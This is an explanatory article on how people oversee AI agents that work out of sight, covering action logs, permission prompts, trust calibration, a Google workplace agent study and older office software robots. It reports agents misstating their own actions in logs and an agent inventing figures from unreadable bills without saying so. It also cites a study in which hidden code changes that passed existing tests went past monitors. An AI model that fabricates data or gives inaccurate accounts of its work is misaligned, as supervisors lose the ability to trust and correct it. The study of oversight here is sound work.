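# How people supervise AI agents whose work they cannot watch: waiting, checking and trust in the workplace

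## What does it mean to supervise an agent you cannot watch?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a folder of files or a programming environment. A chatbot answers a question, whereas an agent given a task starts a series of searches, edits and commands that may run for minutes or hours. The term has no settled definition. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital industries, most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal set by a user. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents work "with much less oversight or assistance from humans" than earlier systems did.

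The person who sets the task is the agent's supervisor, whatever their job title, and is responsible for the result even though they don't see much of the work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe the user's role as shifting from making each decision to overseeing the agent's decisions.

### How an agent works

Agents run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text to a language model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model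 returns a message instead of a tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a competing product, divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with each step depending on the result of the last.

Every turn ends with a message, such as a note that the agent has added the file the user wanted. But Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or changes on the user's machine. A supervisor who reads only the final message is relying on the agent's account of work they haven't yet looked at.

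A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task produces too much, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way. A rule that the supervisor typed at the start may be gone an hour later, and the supervisor may not be able to tell from the finished work.

### Background runs

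A background run is a stretch of agent work done out of the person's sight, leaving their screen and attention free. How much of the work a person could see depends partly on how the agent operates other software. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) compare two routes in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, using the example of booking a one-hour meeting in an online calendar. An agent that uses an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange commands, can create the meeting with one call. An agent that uses the graphical interface opens the calendar page, fills in the fields and clicks the buttons. The API route is usually faster and more reliable, but the user typically sees only the outcome, whereas on the graphical route each click is visible as it happens.

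Even an agent that operates applications by clicking does not always need the user's screen. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen* reports that Codex can operate a Mac with its own cursor while the user keeps working. On Windows, the same feature takes over the active desktop, according to jxnl.co's *Three ways Codex can use a computer*, a practitioner's guide from June 2026. On either system, the agent needs the application it is operating to itself, so OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* advises people who want to keep browsing to give the agent a different browser. A similar distinction separated attended from unattended software robots, the older rule-following programs that operate office applications as a clerk would.

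Even when an agent works in an open window on screen, the person who set the task may be at lunch and not watching.

### Before, during and after the run

An invented example can illustrate the supervisor's options. A finance clerk has 40 supplier invoices as PDF files, a list of payments exported from the company's bank account and a spreadsheet with one row per invoice. The clerk must record which payment settled which invoice, which would take about an hour by hand. Thirty-five of the invoices are easy because each has one payment with the same amount and a matching reference. The other five are harder to match. One payment covers two invoices, another is a few euros short because the bank deducted a fee, and one supplier has sent two invoices for the same amount, of which the company has paid only one. The clerk gives the files to an agent, asks it to fill in the spreadsheet and turns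 to other work.

Before the run, the clerk can write instructions, read the agent's plan and limit what it may access or change. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. Some did a good deal of their oversight before the run. They maintained a file of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and worked out a design with the agent, because changing a design takes less work than changing finished code. Others kept the default settings.

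The clerk might ask for a plan and learn that the agent will match on amount first, then supplier name, then date. That plan has no rule for a payment that covers two invoices, and the clerk can add one in a sentence. But a plan cannot show what is in files that nobody has read yet, and if the clerk has forgotten about bank fees, the plan may well omit them too. The agent also might not follow a good plan. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent sometimes obeys instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". Limits in the software are more reliable than instructions, because an agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay anyone, however it interprets the request.

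During the run, the clerk can watch, approve and interrupt. Many agents display an action log, which records their steps, reasons and screenshots. Some also issue permission prompts, which ask the supervisor to allow a specific action before the agent takes it. IMDA describes a scale of involvement that runs from a person approving every action to a person only observing and perhaps auditing the work later. In between, the agent asks for approval only at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as deleting a database.

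Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft Research, is an example of how much a supervisor could see. Its display shows the plan, a line of text for every action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and stored screenshots (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). With a display like this, the clerk could see the agent open the twelfth invoice, misread the total and type the wrong figure, and would have a chance to stop the mistake before the agent built on it.

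However, the clerk would have to be looking at the right moment and know the correct total. A permission prompt has the same weakness, because a request to write to the spreadsheet looks the same whether the match is right or wrong. The clerk can judge it only with the invoice and the bank record open. Vendors can count approvals and interruptions from usage records, but a click on "allow" is weak evidence that anyone understood the action.

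Logs can also be wrong. In the first of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed 12 employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. One incident doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that reading the log can't replace checking the cart.

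Approving every step also requires someone to be present, which defeats the purpose of a background run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, says that reviewing each action before it happens is ruled out when a task is "long-running" and "unattended". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats approval of each action as impossible once the chain of actions is long enough. It proposes instead reserving human decisions for defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive or reversible the action is. For the clerk, that might mean no prompts for spreadsheet entries and a required prompt before any email to a supplier.

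Verification comes after the run and means checking the agent's output or actions against the task, the sources or the real state of files and systems. The clerk now has the whole result, which is no longer changing, and can choose when to check it. Forty filled rows are little evidence that the entries are correct. If the same payment number appears in two rows, that is correct for the payment that covered two invoices but wrong for the supplier who billed the same amount twice. The clerk can tell which only by going back to the invoices and the bank list.

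Some choices cannot be seen in the result. The agent might have decided to treat any payment within two per cent of the invoice as full settlement. The underpaid invoice would then look like the other paid ones, and the clerk would not know that a rule existed, let alone whether the company accepts it. Sun and colleagues give a similar example from data analysis, where an agent that drops incomplete records changes which population the analysis describes. The choice may be reasonable, but the user would want to know about it. They also tested whether AI monitors could find hidden changes in working software. They made five changes to each project so that it no longer behaved as its documentation described, and kept only changes that left the project's existing tests passing, so a supervisor who relied on those tests would have accepted them all.

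Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they must also oversee the work as it happens. They concede that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, which is a serious practical problem for their remedy. Their claim about outputs is also too strong for small tasks where the reviewer has the sources. The clerk could find nearly everything that matters by comparing all 40 rows with all 40 invoices and the bank list, but this would take much of the hour that the agent was supposed to save.

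Checking afterwards can also come too late. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic notes that these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. The clerk can correct a wrong row in the spreadsheet, but cannot recall a message telling a supplier that the company has already paid.

### The ironies of automation

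People were supervising machines that worked on their own long before language models existed. The classic account of what goes wrong is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

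People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator could not check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company had installed it to decide faster, or on more information, than a person could. The operator could only judge whether the decisions seemed acceptable.

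Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice at the controls. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who steps in suddenly has no time to do this. The failure is also likely to require unusual actions. Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

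Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and warn that continued use weakens the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws part of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so the long-term effect on people who supervise agents is still largely inferred. The comparison with a process plant is imperfect, because the operator of a failing plant may have seconds or minutes to act, while a spreadsheet can be checked tomorrow. The argument about skill applies better to agents. A clerk who matches easy invoices by hand learns which suppliers tend to bill twice and what a bank fee looks like on a statement. After a year of delegating this work, the clerk would see mostly the awkward cases and have less of the experience needed to recognise them.

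### Trust and reliance

A clerk who cannot follow every step and will not recheck every row needs another basis for deciding how much to check. That basis is largely trust, the supervisor's belief that the agent will do the task properly when nobody can check it fully. In the standard treatment, the 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". They define it more strictly as an attitude, resting on beliefs, that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability is essential to the definition, since a clerk who intends to redo all 40 matches by hand is hardly trusting the agent with anything.

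Reliance is what the supervisor does, such as using an output without checking it. Lee and See distinguished reliance from trust because trust guides behaviour without fully determining it. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability also affect what people do. On the last day of the month, a clerk may send off a spreadsheet they have doubts about because there is no time to open the invoices. Another clerk may think the agent is excellent but check every row because the auditor requires it. Anyone who used a survey about trust to predict what these clerks do would be wrong about both.

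Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding errors in behaviour in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

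For work done by AI agents, over-reliance has a narrower meaning. It means accepting work that is wrong when a reasonable check would have caught the error. Accepting the duplicate invoice marked as paid is a clear case, because one look at the bank list would have exposed the mistake. If the clerk accepts the spreadsheet unread and every match is correct, the clerk has relied on the agent, perhaps sensibly, but has not over-relied on it. Nor is it over-reliance to accept a row where the supplier printed the wrong amount on the invoice and the company paid it, because comparing the spreadsheet with the invoice and the bank list would not reveal the error. Whether a check is reasonable still depends on the sum at stake and how long the check takes.

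Parasuraman and Riley used a further term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. They said that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse. If a manager fills the hour the agent saves the clerk with other work, leaving no time to open the invoices, the clerk may well over-rely on the agent even if they trust it very little.

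## How do employees respond to agents working in the background?

The clerk with the 40 invoices chose the task, started the agent and knew it was running. Some workplace agents, called proactive agents, start work without being asked. They read a team's messages and documents, pick out something that seems to need doing and do it. Employees may learn about the work only when they come across the result, and because nobody assigned the task, it can be unclear who should supervise it.

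### Team Agent

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied a proactive agent called Team Agent in ordinary use. More than 20 teams at Google, where the researchers work, used it over five months. The agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to a chat, folder or code repository as it would a new colleague. Team members could ask it to summarise a discussion or find a document. It also filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and created documents without being asked, based on what it had read in the chat.

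Three of the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were research scientists, program managers and a product manager. Four had used Team Agent for five months, and eight had used it for a month or less. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but the interviewers had no part in building it. The interviewers chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the study can show what kinds of reaction occurred but not how common each was.

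Participants reacted very differently to Team Agent. One called it a "lifesaver". Another learned early on not to trust it and began to ignore it. A third had to "watch its every action", which took a lot of work even though the agent was meant to reduce it.

Team Agent found things that people had missed. One participant said it had uncovered a bug in a way that probably no human would have tried. When a technical lead asked it about design documents, it brought up one that a participant had sent a month earlier, which had got lost in the chat. The lead then approved the document.

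Many of Team Agent's errors came from treating every file in a shared folder as current. Teams keep old drafts and half-finished notes, and their members know which ones to disregard. But when two versions of a document differed, Team Agent left comments flagging the difference as a mistake. The participant who had called it a lifesaver also described a morning when developers arrived to a batch of notifications about such comments and lost time looking at false alarms. Team Agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and it tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

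None of these mistakes is hard to recognise, but some affect more people than others. If the invoice agent fills in a wrong row, the clerk who asked for the spreadsheet has to fix it. A wrong comment in a shared document wastes the time of everyone notified, including people who never asked the agent for anything. Qadri and colleagues add that the shared software gave people no easy way to isolate or roll back the agent's changes.

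Team Agent could also affect how colleagues treated each other. One participant said that people had stopped answering requests for help in the team chat because the agent replied first and they assumed someone was handling the problem, even though the agent's reply was no help. This is one person's impression, and the researchers did not count replies before and after the team started using the agent.

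### Earning the freedom to act

Several participants objected to how much Team Agent could do from the start. One compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Another complained, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", and thought they might accept more independence from an agent that had earned it. Qadri and colleagues recommend that a team set tight limits at first on what an agent does unprompted, and loosen them as the agent proves competent.

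Some teams had already tried something similar. One treated Team Agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another used it only in contained situations that a participant called a "walled garden". The participant who wanted the agent to earn its space suggested that it act only on explicit instructions until the team trusts it with those, and then begin to act unprompted. The invoice clerk might ask the agent to propose matches for a month, then let it fill in the easy rows whenever a new bank list arrives, and never give it access to email.

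Starting small limits the damage from an agent's early errors, but it may not show when the agent is ready for more. Managers promote junior employees partly because someone who does easy tasks well will probably cope with slightly harder ones. One participant found that Team Agent did some things very well and others very badly, which they said is unusual in people. An agent could be great at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong. A good debugging record would then justify giving it more debugging work, but not letting it schedule meetings.

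Teams also found it hard to tell whether a correction had worked. One participant described telling the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the participant had no idea where in its memory the change was stored.

The study gives good reasons for widening an agent's freedom in stages, but it did not compare teams that did this with teams that gave the agent full freedom at once. Participants also disagreed about how restrained the agent should be. One hoped it would challenge people as a good program manager does, and another wanted it to chase colleagues about unfinished tasks, while others disliked having an agent tell people what to do. A team that shares one agent has to agree on limits that some members will find too tight or too loose.

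*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries, run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents at work had risen sharply over the past year, but most organisations still restricted what agents could do on their own, and 82% of respondents were worried about accuracy and security. Like the Google employees, these respondents work in technology, and staff in other occupations may respond differently.

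### Knowledge and consent

In a survey by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, only 24% of respondents were "comfortable with AI agents operating in the background without human knowledge" (*Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI*, 2025). By comparison, 75% were comfortable with agents working alongside them and 30% with an agent managing them. Because the 24% figure is for work done "without human knowledge", it may not reflect how people feel about background work they know about.

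Hanover Research ran the survey for Workday in May and June 2025, questioning 2,950 full-time decision-makers and software implementation leaders in North America, the Asia-Pacific region, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Workday's release calls the respondents employees, but they do not represent the workforce as a whole, and many of them probably choose or install such software themselves. People who later find an agent in their documents may be more or less comfortable with it than the respondents were.

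The wording is a bigger problem, because "without human knowledge" could mean that nobody at all knows what the agent is doing. Workday's *The Secret to AI Optimism and Adoption Is Setting Boundaries*, an article about the same survey, instead has "without their knowledge", which would include an agent that the IT department knows about but the respondent does not. In the same sentence, the article also applies the 24% to AI making critical decisions. Computer Weekly's *Workday research* kept the wording of the release, but ITPro's *Workers view agents as 'important teammates'* reported that 24% were comfortable with agents working "autonomously and without human supervision". That is different, because a clerk who starts a background run and goes to lunch leaves the agent unsupervised but still knows that it is running.

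The 24% is therefore better evidence that people dislike secrecy than that they dislike background work. It does not show how many people would mind an agent working out of sight on a task they had given it. Finding out would require a survey that asks the same people about both cases. Neither the release nor the article gives a figure for background work that people know about. The 75% comes closest, but an agent "alongside" someone might be working in full view.

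Workday also claims that experience with agents builds trust. Among respondents whose organisations were still exploring agents, 36% trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% of those whose organisations were further along. But Workday surveyed people only once, and organisations whose leaders already trusted agents may have been quicker to expand their use.

People objected to Team Agent even though every team member had signed a consent agreement before it joined the team. An administrator chose the folders it could read by default, and anyone could tag a message or document to stop the agent reading it. The agent could start private conversations only with people on an approved list. One participant still described the agent as "thrust upon us", and another did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages. Qadri and colleagues point out that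 such safeguards depend on how an administrator sets them up and explains them to the team.

Consenting to an agent's presence also doesn't settle how it should use the information it can access. One participant had put an unfinished poster in the team folder but didn't want anyone to see it yet. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, Team Agent posted the link. It had permission to read the folder, but a human colleague with the same permission would probably have known to wait. The developers did build in one firm rule, that the agent could not draw on its private conversations when acting in the group. This made it less useful to some participants, who wanted to give it background information privately that it could use in the group without repeating.

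Several participants felt that Team Agent was watching them, and one compared it to Big Brother. After it privately criticised people's tone, a participant felt the need to be "super positive all the time". Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to private chats without the agent. Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent gathered and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems already did. Employees seem to have minded the agent more because it behaved like a colleague and commented on what it read.

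Participants who saw the agent as their own team's experiment were more patient with its faults. The researchers conclude that teams should decide for themselves whether to adopt such an agent, rather than have managers impose one. This advice is sensible, but the interviews cannot show that having a choice made people more patient. People who like an agent may also be more likely to remember choosing it.

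### Software robots

Office staff worked with software robots before AI agents. Oshri and Plugge (2021), in *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, interviewed 15 people at KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that began using such software in 2016 and had automated 20 financial processes with five robots. Factory workers can see what a robot is doing and adjust to it, but the software robots' work was almost invisible to the bank's employees. Many of them had done the same tasks by hand for more than a decade and did not believe that a program could do that work. Once the robots had taken over parts of a process, employees became confused about who was doing what.

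They also had to finish whatever the robots could not. If a field that should hold a number contained letters, the robot listed the case as an exception for a person to repair. A programmer at the bank said that 20% of transactions became exceptions in a trial. The design called for a robot to handle 2,000 transactions a week, which at that rate would have left people 400 cases to repair. Some employees traced the exceptions to their causes and helped to redesign the process. Others were discouraged by correcting single entries in work they no longer saw as a whole, and looked for other jobs, although the bank made hardly anyone redundant. The interviewees were largely managers, programmers and process specialists, so much of this is their account of how other people felt.

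KAS Bank tried to make the robots' work easier to see. It demonstrated the robots to staff before and after they went into service, and hung charts in the team offices showing which steps the robot did and where a person might have to intervene. One manager said the trial and the charts had helped build trust. The bank also named the robots after comic-book heroes, and employees began to talk about them as co-workers. Opinions about giving an agent a friendly identity were more divided at Google. One team gave Team Agent a name and female pronouns, while a participant outside that team did not want it to act human or praise them.

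The best figures here on how a team's work changes come from a small case study. Parker and Appel (2021), in *On the Path to Artificial Intelligence*, followed seven employees of a financial services firm for three months before and three months after a robot began entering new clients' details. The robot, which used some machine learning rather than only following rules, typed in the data, and an employee checked the entries. Staff said they were happier at work and felt less pressure to get through calls. By the third month the robot was handling 60% of the team's new investment requests, compared with the 80% the firm had expected. It saved each employee an estimated two hours a month.

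The team also completed more of the requests meant for it, up from 33% in April 2018 to 77% in September. Other departments had to deal with the rest. Parker and Appel credit the robot with much of this improvement, but their monthly figures don't clearly support them. The share had already risen to 51% in June, before the robot started in July. If it had kept rising at the same average pace, it would have reached about 77% in September anyway. The study had no comparison team, so it can't show how much the robot contributed.

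Other measures were mixed. Clients' ratings of the service rose slightly overall, but the average rating for preparation fell from 99.2% to 94.1%. Employees used to learn about each client while typing in the details, and they learned less from a check that took about a minute. The number of errors did not clearly fall. Employees also believed they were spending longer on the phone with each client, but the average call length had not increased. This mismatch is a reason for caution about studies based only on interviews, including the one of Team Agent.

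The drop in preparation resembles what Bainbridge wrote about operators who lose their familiarity with a plant, except that it appeared within three months. An agent that matches invoices could have the same effect on the clerk, who may not learn that a supplier has changed its bank details until the supplier calls.

### When people take the work back

Some organisations withdraw their software robots and have people do the tasks by hand again. *Improving Trust between Humans and Software Robots in Robotic Process Automation*, del Río Ortega, Marrella and colleagues' report of a 2024 expert seminar, says this happens to "many" robots, but the evidence for that is weak. It cites a 2022 study by Artur Modliński of the University of Lodz and colleagues, one of whom also co-edited the seminar report. According to Science in Poland's *Scientists investigate trend of people taking over jobs of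 robots*, the study was qualitative research among managers who used software robots, and it found that withdrawal was still rare. Interviews like these can show why organisations withdraw robots, but not how often they do so.

Several of the reasons had little to do with employees' attitudes. New laws or changed internal procedures made some robots obsolete, others had faulty code, and some firms lacked the money or experts to update the software. But managers also blamed themselves for being too enthusiastic, and said employees were usually dissatisfied when a robot was introduced without preparing the team. Some managers had seen employees "steal" tasks back from robots that were doing them correctly.

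That last observation is the most relevant to agents because it means good performance does not guarantee acceptance. In the seminar report, Bisconti, Marrella and three other researchers propose measuring trust by how willing a person is to give up control of a task. By this standard, someone who uses a robot but monitors it closely and reviews all its work does not trust it, and neither did the Team Agent user who watched its every action. The proposal still needs testing. An employee might take a task back because they fear for their job or like the work, even if they believe the robot does it well.

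### From fixed rules to agents

Much of the advice from these cases applies to agents with little change. Employees need to know in advance which tasks the software will take over, and whom to ask when something looks wrong. Managers should also find out what people learn from a routine task before automating it. Otherwise, employees may lose the preparation that the task gave them, a loss that Parker and Appel recorded.

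KAS Bank's wall charts would be harder to reproduce for AI agents. A software robot follows the same rules every time, so its chart stays accurate until someone changes the program. An agent chooses its steps during each run, so a chart could show only what it usually does. A list of what the agent may read, change and send would apply to every run, but to learn what it did on a particular day, someone would have to check that day's action log or the work itself.

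A more serious difference is how agents handle exceptions. The robots at KAS Bank flagged the entries they could not process, which was tedious for the staff but showed them where to look. When Team Agent found two conflicting versions of a document, it decided that one was wrong and left a comment. An agent matching invoices could similarly settle a doubtful case with a plausible guess, and the clerk would see an ordinary filled row. A short list of exceptions from a software robot suggests that most of the data was in order, but from an agent it may mean only that the agent guessed more often.

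Early tests also go out of date. Team Agent's developers used the deployment to keep improving its design, so a team that tested it in the first month may have been working with a rather different agent by the fifth. A team that gives an agent more freedom because of its record should repeat some of the early checks whenever the developers change the agent.

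## Why can watching an agent use up the time it saves?

An agent saves time only if its supervisor can do something else while it runs. The finance clerk from the invoice example needs 60 minutes to match the 40 invoices by hand. Suppose briefing the agent takes 5 minutes, the run takes 25 and checking the spreadsheet takes 10. One run in five contains a mistake that takes 30 minutes to repair, so repairs average 6 minutes per run. We can use these invented figures to compare what the clerk might do during the run.

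| Clerk's minutes | By hand | Agent, unwatched | Agent, watched | Slower agent, watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Briefing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Watching | 0 | 0 | 25 | 45 |
| Checking | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Repairs, on average | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 21 | 46 | 66 |
| Saved | – | 39 | 14 | −6 |

A clerk who does other work during the run saves 39 minutes, while one who watches from start to finish saves 14. If the run takes 45 minutes, a clerk who watches all of it would have finished 6 minutes sooner by hand.

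The clerk can lose the time an agent spends on a task even without deciding to watch it. The agent may take over the computer, so the clerk cannot do other work. Even if the computer is free, the clerk may keep going back to check whether the agent has finished or got stuck.

### Agents that need the screen

An agent that clicks through applications with the clerk's own mouse and keyboard keeps the clerk from using that computer until it finishes. Companies that used software robots had the same problem. *Attended Vs Unattended Robots*, by UiPath, which sells such robots, describes two kinds that the company offered. An attended robot runs on the employee's everyday machine, and the employee starts it, for instance to look for documentation about a customer's support ticket. An unattended robot runs long or repetitive jobs under the control of a central program, usually on its own machine.

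Many AI agents don't need a screen because they can exchange commands directly with other software, as in the calendar example from Zhang and colleagues. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's help page for an agent that does office work, Claude first tries connectors, which are direct links to services such as Gmail or Slack. It then tries a browser, and operates other applications on the screen only if neither works. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* that agents tended to write programs rather than click, even for design work, with a program-use rate of 93.8%. The clerk's invoices, payment list and spreadsheet are all files, so an agent could match them without using the screen. It would need the screen if the company kept its payments in an old accounting program that could be operated only that way.

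Vendors have begun to give the agent a separate place to work. On a Mac with macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows and leaves the pointer and keyboard to the user. It asks permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. The feature arrived at the start of September, according to Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026). But Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that the version of Claude Code that runs in a text terminal hides the user's other applications while it controls the screen, and that only one session at a time can use the machine. Whether someone can keep working while Claude uses their computer therefore depends on which Anthropic product they opened.

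Whether someone can keep using their computer while OpenAI's Codex works on it has depended on the operating system. Codex took over the desktop on Windows but not on a Mac, where several Codex agents can work at once, The Decoder reports. Codex can also carry on after the user has locked a Mac and left. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, it then covers every display and locks the Mac again if it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer, so a clerk can go to lunch while it works but can't answer email on that Mac.

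Microsoft has tested a more general solution for Windows, called an agent workspace, which gives the agent its own user account and desktop so that it can work while the person uses theirs. In December 2025 this was still a preview feature that an administrator had to turn on, as Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains. A known problem was that people shutting down their computer could get a warning that someone else was still using it. Agents can also run on a vendor's machines. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reports that earlier agents of this kind worked in the cloud with a browser and a Linux command line. This leaves the clerk's computer free, but the agent couldn't use an accounting program installed only on that computer.

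Even on separate desktops, the clerk and the agent could both be editing the same spreadsheet, because Microsoft's agents can get permission to read and change the user's Documents folder. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes how programmers can avoid this problem by letting Codex work in a separate copy of the project. The clerk could likewise give the agent a copy of the spreadsheet instead of the original.

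Even vendors whose agents leave the user's screen free recommend some supervision. OpenAI tells users to stay present for anything involving payments, accounts or security settings. Anthropic recommends monitoring Claude's work, especially early on.

### What watching would have to save

Watching can save time if the supervisor stops the agent before it builds on a mistake. In the invoice example, though, watching the whole run takes 25 minutes, while checking and repairs together average 16. Even if watching made both unnecessary, the clerk would spend 9 minutes more than with an unwatched agent. With the 45-minute run, the difference would be 29 minutes.

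Watching the whole 25-minute run is worth the time only if it prevents at least 25 minutes of later work on average. If the clerk has a one-in-five chance of seeing an error worth stopping, stopping it has to save 125 minutes. Some errors do cause that much work. An agent that emails 40 suppliers about the wrong invoices could cause days of correspondence, as well as a loss of goodwill that a count of minutes leaves out. An error in a spreadsheet that nobody has used yet rarely causes that much work.

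Watching only the start of the run is easier to justify. If the clerk watches for three minutes and sees that the agent has opened last month's bank list, the clerk can restart the run with the right one. Those three minutes save as much time as they take if they cut average repairs from 6 minutes to 3. They will do so only if serious mistakes tend to appear early, which is likely for a wrong file and less likely for a strange payment in row 37.

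The calculation also assumes that someone who watches will notice the errors. In the experiments Bainbridge cited, people's visual attention failed after half an hour, which is slightly longer than the 25-minute run but shorter than the 45-minute one. Some errors are also hard to see even when a person watches closely. In one of the tasks that Wang and colleagues set, an agent had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read them, so it made up plausible figures and did not mention this in its reasoning. When the researchers used software to summarise what agents had done, the summaries often just restated the user's instructions. A clerk relying on one such summary would have read about a program that extracted data from five receipts, and seen no sign that the agent had invented the five entries.

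Reading a log properly is slow. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight participants answered questions about the logs of finished runs, such as which files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. With a standard log viewer, they took an average of 145 seconds per question and got 80% right. With AgentGUI, the researchers' own display, they took 90 seconds and got 93% right. Each log came with 14 or 15 questions, and at these speeds 14 answers would take about 34 minutes with the standard viewer and 21 with AgentGUI. The participants also had help, since the questions included guidance on where to look. The runs were machine-learning experiments, which probably leave more complicated logs than invoice matching does, but even with AgentGUI, 14 answers at that speed would use up most of the clerk's 25 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues add that some simple questions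 about a run, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

People may also spend time with an agent without judging its work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, described staying active in an interaction without really thinking about its content. One associated this with tiredness and slouching. The clerk in the table who watches for 25 minutes may spend far less time scrutinizing the agent's work.

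### Waits too short to leave

Users can avoid these problems by leaving the agent to run, and some users of Magentic-UI wanted to do other work in the meantime. This is fairly easy during a 25-minute run, but many waits are much shorter. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies micro-waits, which last from seconds to minutes and are too long to watch comfortably but too short for other serious work.

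The study began with interviews of 12 people at a large technology company, including four software engineers, four people in design roles and four researchers. All but one used agents several times a day. The interviewers asked each person to describe their two or three most recent waits, since people may remember particular occasions better than their general habits.

Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, as when one person saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped the run. But participants mostly found the logs illegible and felt they were wasting their time. One with no technical background could not evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." Another watched for the agent to finish but kept missing the moment it did.

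Eleven of the 12 participants had switched to other work during a wait, and seven had turned to their phones or social media. It was hard to choose an activity that would fit the wait, because a run might take "within five seconds, or like an hour", as one participant put it. The other activity often held their attention for longer than they intended. Some opened a second chat to plan their next request while they waited. The new chat had none of the running job's context, and they sometimes had to start another agent to gather it again.

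Research on interruptions usually measures the disruption of leaving a task by how long it takes to resume it. Pu and colleagues argue that an agent is different because it may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so the person has to monitor two things at once. Six participants in their later experiment described having to break off from a side task to deal with the agent. One said, "you're constantly checking — your vigilance is everywhere."

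The same problem can arise in a longer run, where it mainly causes a delay. The invoice agent might stop after 3 minutes to ask whether one payment can cover two invoices. If the clerk returns after 25 minutes, as planned, the agent will have been idle for 22 minutes. The clerk has lost no working time, but the spreadsheet will be late. Checking every five minutes would limit the delay. If each check takes a minute, including the time to get back into the other work, four checks reduce the time saved from 39 minutes to 35. A reliable notification would take less of the clerk's time, and some agents already send one when they finish.

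### A side chat for the wait

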